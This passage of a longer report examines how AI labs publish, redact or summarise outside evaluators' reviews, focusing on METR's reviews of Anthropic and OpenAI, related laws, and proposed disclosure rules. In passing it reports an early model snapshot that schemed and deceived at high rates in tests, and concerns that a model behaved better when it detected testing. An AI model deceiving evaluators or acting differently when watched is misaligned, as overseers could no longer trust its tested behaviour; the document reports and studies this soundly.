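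The size of a cut doesn't determine its importance. If Larkfield, the imaginary lab from earlier sections, removed one number from a 60-page review, and that number was the share of sabotage attempts its monitor missed, readers would lose the main result. METR's rule would let METR warn readers about this cut, while a rule about large cuts might not.

Delays can also matter, because a critical report that comes out a month after a model's launch will reach fewer of the people deciding whether to use it. OpenAI can ask for a delay but can't require one, though an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

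### Terms at other labs

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's risk-report pilot in early 2026. METR (2026) says each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It then made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

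Those terms covered one project. Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft do not appear to have published general rules on who controls an outside reviewer's report. Charnock and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety framework says it uses external evaluations "as appropriate." That phrase does not commit the company to commissioning or publishing any particular review. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments, but neither company has said much about letting reviewers publish their findings. They may have good terms that they have not announced.

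| Arrangement | Who controls the text | What the lab can remove | What reviewers can say about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | METR | Sensitive non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depend on them |
| Anthropic with new evaluators | The evaluator, subject to Anthropic's approval | Anything, by refusing approval | No public terms |
| OpenAI with outside evaluators | The evaluator | Confidential information | That OpenAI made large cuts |
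| METR's 2026 pilot with four labs | METR | The lab's own non-public evidence | METR flagged those highly relevant to its conclusions |
| xAI and Microsoft | No public terms | No public terms | No public terms |

### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence." According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged in its 22 September document the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

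Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both sources said the labs still wanted strict control on 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a week after that.

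The labs worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also list supervision as a way to protect intellectual property, along with waiting periods before an evaluator can take another job. But staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is present.

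Reuters relied on anonymous accounts of a negotiation, in which companies may ask for more than they expect to get. Still, the companies' replies contradict little of the story. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its work with evaluators, but confirmed that it approves reports from new ones. This confirmation is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said a month earlier. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a lab that decides which details are confidential can still have a lot of control over a report. Another person told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

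Amodei's promise also covered only key findings. A lab can keep such a promise and still remove the supporting evidence that readers need to check those findings, as Anthropic did with METR's November report.

### Blocking a report and rewriting it

A lab with the power to approve reports can block a report or insist on changes. Insisting on changes can mislead readers more. In the earlier figures, an outside review has a 0.8 chance of being favourable if Larkfield's model is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is not. Suppose readers know that a new evaluator has finished a review.

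If Larkfield can only publish the report or block it, readers lose very little. They can assume that a blocked report was critical, and a published favourable report still has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2. Now suppose that Larkfield uses its approval to bargain, and gets half of all critical reports rewritten until they sound favourable. Readers would then see a favourable report for 90 percent of safe models and 70 percent of unsafe ones:

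(0.8 + 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.29.

A favourable report would raise a reader's belief that the model is safe from 80 to 84 percent if the reader knew about the rewriting. An unedited favourable report would raise it to 89 percent, as would any favourable report if the reader didn't know about the rewriting.

A lab gains more from blocking a report when readers don't know the review exists. Anthropic publicly names its evaluators, which limits what it could gain by refusing to approve a report.

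### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Labs mostly choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. Labs can also turn an evaluator down. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It did promise "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had shown that it would investigate a major lab when it reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a publication rule applies only to reviews that take place, so it could not have revealed what the British institute would have found.

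Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is difficult when the company pays them. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the same announcement that the arrangement should not work this way. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors. Neither case shows that payment changed a report, but in the Gujarat experiment, audits were far more honest when factories no longer chose and paid their auditors.

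An evaluator can also depend on a lab without taking a fee. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it hard for any one lab to put financial pressure on it. But it still needs labs to give it access, and it uses their models for free. METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships was one reason it let companies leave its pilot with the four labs quietly, and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. A report can therefore lose material even when the evaluator has full control of the text, because the evaluator decides that a sentence isn't worth disputing.

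A ban on working at two labs at once could make evaluators more dependent on the labs they review if it applied to whole organisations. Each evaluator would then rely on one lab for access, and nobody could compare labs from the inside. If the ban applied only to individuals, an organisation such as METR, which has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, could still send different people to each lab.

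### How often labs respond in public

Although no one outside the labs can count the findings they withheld, researchers can track how labs respond to published ones. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

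The researchers classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard by the labs' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent).

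Labs may have ignored fewer than 86 percent of the serious problems, because a lab that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. If labs had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems counted as having no response, the share they ignored would be 43 percent. The result is still bad for trust, because outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from inaction.

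The study also covers only published findings. If, for illustration, evaluators and labs had withheld one adverse finding for each one they published, the true share of adverse findings would be 32 percent (422 of 1,331) instead of 19 percent. Many of the reports came from people who did not need a lab's permission to publish, so the real gap might be much smaller.

Governments also did little about the findings. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

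Broader measures of openness are also discouraging, though they are less relevant to outside reviews. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI developers on what they disclose, the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Part of the drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, grades labs on their safety practices partly through a questionnaire. No company got better than a C+ in 2025, but labs can choose whether to respond, so the questionnaire also has a selection problem.

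### What the law requires labs to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to include the evaluators' own reports. Larkfield could comply by saying that it considered the risk low and that two outside firms had tested the model.

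The law is stricter about redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator or court might therefore be able to check later whether a redaction was justified. These duties cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that built a dangerous model with less computing power could be exempt.

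The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that month. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality terms permit. They publish a summarised version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Regulators can therefore see much more than the public, which gives some protection against a lab that hides a serious finding but doesn't help a customer compare two system cards.

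The Illinois law SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with that section of the law. The audit covers the company's conduct, so a lab could pass it and still have received several harsh reviews of its models. The audit clause doesn't itself make the auditor's findings public.

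Voluntary arrangements have filled some of the gap at the US federal level. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had declined to publish its own AI security framework. Organisations on the left and right asked for its release and warned that a lack of accountability would damage public trust.

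### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four options for what the public learns from an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the scope, the findings and the evidence for them, the main limitations, and any recommendations the lab had not yet addressed.

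In the earlier example, Larkfield's safeguards failed in three of 20 attempts, and its summary called them "effective in most attempts." That description would be accurate for any number of failures from zero to nine, and only a detailed report would give the real number. A statement saying only that the review took place would at least tell readers whom to ask.

A detailed report mainly prevents selective summaries. It can also show that a review's scope was narrow, but it can't widen that scope. To address scope, Charnock and colleagues separately propose that evaluators get any information they request unless the lab gives them a specific reason for refusing. These measures wouldn't stop a lab from picking a lenient evaluator, but the quarterly schedule would make it harder to commission reviews only when the lab expects good news. Readers would also notice if a report were missing.

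Attackers could use the list of unaddressed recommendations to find weaknesses that are still open. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing only the number and severity of open problems, and describing each one after the lab has fixed it. Some findings, such as a method for extracting instructions for a biological weapon, may never be safe to publish in detail.

Charnock and colleagues also want the lab to publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations it will adopt and how. Readers could then match each fix to a finding, which would address the problem the Belfer Center researchers measured. OpenAI did something similar with the critics of its gpt-oss tests.

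### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra argues for publishing evidence because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and labs' safety claims are usually too vague to verify or disprove. Even an excellent evaluator's verdict is therefore a judgement on an open scientific question. Publishing the evidence would bring in scientists from outside the labs, who, Cotra points out, gain less from fast progress than lab employees do.

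Another of Cotra's arguments conflicts with the labs' main reason for secrecy. Cotra wants labs to learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Sharing such details privately is socially and legally difficult for competitors, so they rely mainly on public documents. But Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

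The two positions are compatible if the information that would make a competitor safer differs from the information that would make it faster, as it often does. The design of a system for monitoring AI agents probably helps competitors mostly with safety, while a more efficient training method helps them mostly with speed. But if a reviewer wants to know how much AI is accelerating Larkfield's own research, the best evidence may be a description of the techniques that produced the acceleration, which competitors would like to copy. Larkfield would then have good reason to redact that description, but readers could fairly complain that they could not check the conclusion.

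One partial solution is to let an oversight body read the full review, so that it could at least object to redactions that hide a danger. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the lab's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that fails. Labs could also release redacted passages once they had lost their commercial value, which in AI might take only a year or two.

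Publishing evidence makes misleading summaries and lenient evaluators easier to spot. It doesn't help when the lab never releases a review, and heavy redaction can undo most of the benefit. Publishing evidence also takes time that evaluators could spend on further tests, which is part of the reason Cotra gives for not expecting perfect transparency.

### Giving evaluators control of the text

Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the lab see a report before publication and giving it a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the lab couldn't cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, and would tell readers whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions. METR's terms with Anthropic already come close to this.

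This rule prevents the rewriting described above and makes the lab's summary less important, since readers can compare it with the evaluator's own words. But "sensitive" is hard to define narrowly, because the same fact can be a trade secret and reveal a danger. A contract could list categories of sensitive information, such as training methods and computing power, and require the lab to state which category justifies each cut. A neutral person could then read the full text and settle disputes.

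Evaluators have seen both the original and the published version of a report, so they could also check whether a lab's redactions follow its interests. Suppose that half the passages in a report are critical, and the lab redacts ten passages. If the lab chose them without regard to criticism, the chance that nine or more were critical would be only about 1 percent. An evaluator could publish the number of critical passages redacted without revealing any secrets. A lopsided count would not prove bad faith, since passages about failures often contain the most technical detail, but it would be a reason to ask the lab for an explanation.

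Even a reviewer with editorial control may soften a report before the lab has seen it, for fear of losing access, and no redaction notice would show this. Longer contracts that a lab can't end over an unfavourable report would probably help more than giving reviewers more rights over the text.

### A public list of every review

A public list would record each outside review when the lab commissions it, with the reviewer's name, the subject, the date and, later, whether a report was published. Like clinical trial registration, it would show readers how many reviews were commissioned in total. In the earlier calculation, three favourable reviews were either strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on that total.

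The list of reviews would require labs to reveal very little. An entry needn't contain any findings, so it wouldn't help anyone misuse a model. It could reveal that an unannounced model exists, but the lab could delay the entry until the model's release or list the review under a code name at first. Labs' worries about secrecy are therefore a much weaker argument against a list than against publishing every report in full.

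Getting labs to register outside reviews is harder. Pressure from leading journals did much to get clinical trials registered, but AI labs don't have to satisfy journals. Evaluators might be able to apply similar pressure, because there are few of them and labs want their endorsement. They could refuse to start work until both sides had registered the review, so that a lab could not hide it without the evaluator's help.

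Some joint action of this kind has begun. The AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, September 2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with conditions for embedding evaluators at both companies. But a few firms that agreed to unlisted work could undercut the rest. The law offers a firmer basis. SB 53 already makes large developers report how far outside evaluators were involved, and an amendment could require them to state the number of reviews and name the reviewers.

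METR's page of updates lists ten reviews of particular labs' models, monitoring systems or safety claims between late October 2025 and early November 2026. Seven concern Anthropic and three concern OpenAI. Because these are all published reviews, a reader can't tell how many others METR did, or whether labs that don't appear refused to take part, were never asked, or kept the results private.

Even with a complete list of reviews, a lab could still be selective. Larkfield could informally ask three firms what they thought of its model and hire only the friendliest, as Indian companies seem to have done when rejected credit ratings became public. It could also commission one large review, which would appear as a single entry, and choose which of the thousands of test results to publish. The list would need a definition of a review, or labs would label unfavourable reviews "consultations" to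 keep them off it. A sensible definition might cover any agreement that gives an outsider special access or money to test a model or criticise a safety claim.

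## Cases of outside criticism that AI labs published, cut or summarised

Most of the well-documented cases are METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR publishes the reviews itself and describes what it had to leave out, so readers can see fairly precisely where something is missing. The cases run from October 2025, when Anthropic cut a few technical details, to November 2026, when it cut most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

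### Small redactions that METR could judge

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It described the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. It released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

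METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated 16 of Anthropic's claims. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found significant problems with the reasoning or evidence for five claims, but none that changed the overall conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in harmful ways that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely.

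Anthropic also gave METR the full report alongside the redacted one and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts, using four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly small amounts, about training methods, training data, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons sound? | Yes, every cut concerned misuse or commercially sensitive information |
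| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's interests reasonably against the public's? | Yes, publishing the passages would have brought little benefit or done harm |
| Materiality | Do any of the cuts matter to METR's assessment? | Only the details of how much computing power went into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differs from it |

METR's answer about materiality shows where readers have to take its word. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was low-risk on the basis of information that Anthropic had redacted, so outsiders can't check that part of the verdict. At METR's request, Anthropic added a short description of what it had cut on these points. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in place, so readers could be fairly confident that unmarked passages were complete. METR's answer about balance is a weaker safeguard, because METR was judging the interests of a company whose cooperation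 it would need again.

Some material stayed private without appearing as a redaction in Anthropic's report. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's own assessment depended on. METR published the questions but was unable to publish the answers.

Anthropic also revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published review lists nine minor and three significant ones. Since some of the published issues were new, at least 11 of the original 23 had disappeared. This is partly a success, because Anthropic fixed some of the problems. But a reader who compared labs by counting published criticisms would favour a lab that had shown its reviewer a draft over one that had not. METR disclosed the earlier counts in a footnote, which most readers probably missed.

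METR welcomed the arrangement and called Anthropic's openness about its redactions a major improvement. One commenter under Anthropic's announcement compared the news to the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel in which researchers awaken a hostile superintelligence. The commenter was reacting to the report's subject and did not mention the redactions.

### Two reviews of the same report

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. It published a separate review of each, with an appendix on the differences. It advised people to read the review of the February version, because that covered the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

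METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly worried that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement was therefore based partly on evidence from after the model's release, which could not have supported a decision to release it.

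### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it rejected

In May 2026, METR assessed part of another Anthropic document, the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported this. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

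Many of METR's objections concerned a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. A small sample is a serious problem when a company wants to show that something is rare. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a researcher. The share of all staff who think it can might still be as high as 14 percent, because a sample of 20 would then miss all of them about one time in 20:

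0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer would hardly change the figures, but readers of a company's summary can't catch this kind of mistake. METR objected to the wider argument too, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

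A lab could easily give a misleading summary of this verdict. If Larkfield, the imaginary lab used throughout, received the same review, it could write in its system card that "an independent evaluator agreed that the risk is very low." That would be true, but it would leave out that the evaluator found Larkfield's argument inadequate. Readers would probably then trust Larkfield's next risk report more than they should, since a lab that reaches the right answer by poor reasoning may get the next one wrong.

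METR published both an original and an updated review because Anthropic was planning to change the report. The updated review alone would not have shown readers how weak the first version of the report was, and Anthropic could have complained that the original review alone was out of date. As in March, METR recommended the original review.

It is less clear what happened to the public report afterwards. One copy of METR's page includes a paragraph in which METR expects Anthropic to change the public version in line with the updated review, and promises a further review if other changes affect its opinion. Another copy (METR, 2026) omits that paragraph and adds a footnote. Readers who want to know whether Anthropic corrected the report therefore have to compare the versions themselves.

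The May case also shows that a lab can withhold evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, including internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. All four criteria from October concern redactions, so they barely apply to evidence that a lab never put into its report.

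The publication of this harsh review is a sign of Anthropic's candour if Anthropic could have blocked it, because strategic labs rarely release damaging reviews, as argued earlier. If METR was free to publish regardless of Anthropic's wishes, Anthropic still deserves credit for its earlier decision to give a reviewer access on those terms, but that decision is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves once it knows the news is bad.

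### OpenAI's list of rejected recommendations

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, reviewed OpenAI's misuse tests for gpt-oss before its release on 5 August 2025. In the model card published with gpt-oss, OpenAI said that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11.

| Recommendations | Number | OpenAI acted on |
|---|---|---|
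| Marked by reviewers as urgent | 12 | 9 |
| Others | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 11 |

OpenAI accepted three quarters of the urgent recommendations and a fifth of the rest. For example, it clarified its assumptions about the skills and resources of a poorly funded attacker, and added a test of the model's ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, using questions that were not in its training data.

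OpenAI rejected a recommendation to stop using an older test of the same skill in its risk thresholds. The reviewers thought the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a gap. Reviewers also wanted OpenAI to more often give the model several attempts at each task and count the best one. OpenAI did some of this and expected little gain from doing more.

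Readers may side with the reviewers on either point, but they can at least see the disagreement. A lab that listed only the advice it had followed would look more responsive but tell readers much less. OpenAI still wrote the account itself, so readers relied on the company to describe the criticisms fairly.

METR published its own summary on 23 October. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, the summary details METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. OpenAI's account combines the advice of all the reviewers, so readers can use METR's summary to check how OpenAI presented METR's criticism, but would need similar summaries from SecureBio and Kang to check the rest.

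In another case from 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early snapshot of the model, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in tests. Anthropic did not release that snapshot, and said in the card that it had since largely fixed the problem.

### A speed estimate without most of its evidence

The largest known redactions are in METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

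Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not hold for messier work. METR guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

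The public version includes several estimates based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The index comes from the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
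| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later improvement look too large. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the public evidence could therefore reasonably estimate a much smaller acceleration than METR does.

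METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. This is much better than a general warning because readers can see which parts of the argument they can't check. However, METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

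The hidden evidence was not necessarily more alarming than the public evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might have led outside experts to a higher or lower estimate.

Some of the published evidence was weak. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff gave an average estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. It also reported that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic may well have had good commercial reasons for cutting better evidence and leaving this in, but readers can now find the striking figures more easily than the reliable ones.

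It is hard to tell whether these redactions count as selective publication. They left the conclusion visible, although it was worrying for safety, and Anthropic later said it broadly agreed with that conclusion. Readers also disagree about what counts as bad news. Rapid progress alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it might attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out. Anthropic's commercial explanation for the redactions is plausible, and nothing in the public version contradicts it.

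### Reactions to the November redactions

Press coverage varied widely in how much attention it gave the redactions. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani (2026) gave them one sentence, saying the redactions had limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Someone who read only that story would have learned a lot about the speed of research but almost nothing that bore on Anthropic's candour. Bot Mutiny put the redactions in its headline. Brinsa wrote mainly about secrecy, and complained about how little of the evidence outsiders get to see and how late they see it.

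In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in order to get a report at all. He took METR to be implying that its hidden evidence made a stronger case than its public evidence. Participants in the laboratory experiments were usually too generous about missing information, but Mowshowitz, a specialist, assumed that the missing evidence supported the more worrying conclusion. METR had given him some reason to assume this by saying which findings depended on that evidence.

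Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for its openness but did not want the public to rely on it. He suggested that Congress should demand the full report, and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

Not all of METR's own staff could see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote as a METR employee who had neither worked on the assessment nor read the unredacted version. She compared the public version with Anthropic's safety policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress. The threshold is met if overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated research could plausibly explain this. In documents for its share sale that week,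 Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra and Anthropic could honestly disagree, because METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks and the policy refers to capabilities overall, but outsiders would need more of the evidence to determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

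The sharpest dispute was with a committee of the British House of Commons, which asked for the full text on 27 November. White (2026) refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She described the redactions as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still show the material to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that leading AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

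Byrne seems to have believed Anthropic's reason for the omission, but it increased his concern. He was judging the company's priorities as well as its honesty. His reply complicates the suggestion, from the experiments on people who refuse to answer questions, that readers might forgive a gap if they believed the reason for it. Readers might respond more kindly to a lab that cuts a passage to protect the public from misuse than to one that cuts the same passage to stay ahead of competitors.

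Byrne's request also shows that a lab can choose what to reveal to each audience. Anthropic had shown the evidence to METR but would not show it to the committee. METR had a contract with the company and staff who could interpret the data. A parliamentary committee has democratic authority but may be worse at keeping secrets, though an agreement to read the evidence in confidence could reduce that risk.

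### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day as its assessment of research speed, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen both the public and private versions, so it could compare what Anthropic told each audience.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

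METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Chan and Huamani quote METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

The public wording worked like the vague statements in the Munich experiment, in which senders gave a range instead of a number. "Faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" covers any factor between one and two. A trusting reader might guess the midpoint, 1.5, but a sceptical reader would assume the least reassuring figure the wording allowed, just under two, and would have been almost exactly right.

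The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial as a measurement, but two was the figure in Anthropic's policy. If, for illustration, the uncertainty around an estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it would have put the chance lower. Even so, "not yet" sounds much more certain than the private version.

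METR thought that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk and that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These views are consistent, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But readers of the public version had less reason to suspect that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The public wording spread before METR could comment on it. On 14 August, Benzinga told investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that Anthropic did not yet believe AI was making its research twice as fast. Benzinga reported the public claim accurately and had no way of knowing how close the private estimate was.

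This omission may have misled readers more than the much larger redactions in November did. METR had warned readers about those redactions and told them its conclusion anyway, whereas readers in August had no comparable guide to what the phrase left out. Anthropic could have corrected the impression with one short sentence, such as "our estimate is close to two", which seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. Still, Anthropic gave METR the private version knowing that METR would review the public one, which a company determined to hide the difference probably would not have done.

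### When only the lab's version was available

In most of these cases, people could read the lab's account well before METR's.

| Lab's document | METR's public response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | 23 October 2025 | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Released with the report | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 4 weeks |
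| Anthropic's risk report, February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's risk report, public by 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | At least 11 weeks |

The labs may not have caused these gaps, since a careful review takes time. The gap for gpt-oss also mattered less because OpenAI's own document included the reviewers' recommendations. But the effect on readers resembles temporary withholding. Filmgoers who bought tickets before the reviews came out could not get their money back, and similarly, a customer or official who relied on the August report might have made decisions long before November.

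A late review is also less useful because AI changes quickly. METR published its criticism of the August wording six weeks after it had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. By then, readers were learning whether an older group of models had crossed a warning threshold. Releasing the report and the review together, as in October 2025, avoided this problem. It may have delayed the report, but nobody had to form an opinion from the lab's account alone.

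### Google, Meta and reviews that never appeared

The clearest case involving Google and Meta is METR's pilot study in early 2026, which also covered Anthropic and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It gave each company a private report and published a joint one.

METR stated at the top of the joint report that no redaction by any company was important to its conclusions unless the report said so. This gives readers some assurance about Google and Meta, neither of which has had a public dispute with METR like the one over Anthropic's August wording. But readers can't compare the private reports with the public one. The August comparison for Anthropic revealed a problem that a list of redactions might have missed, and METR has published no similar comparison for Google or Meta.

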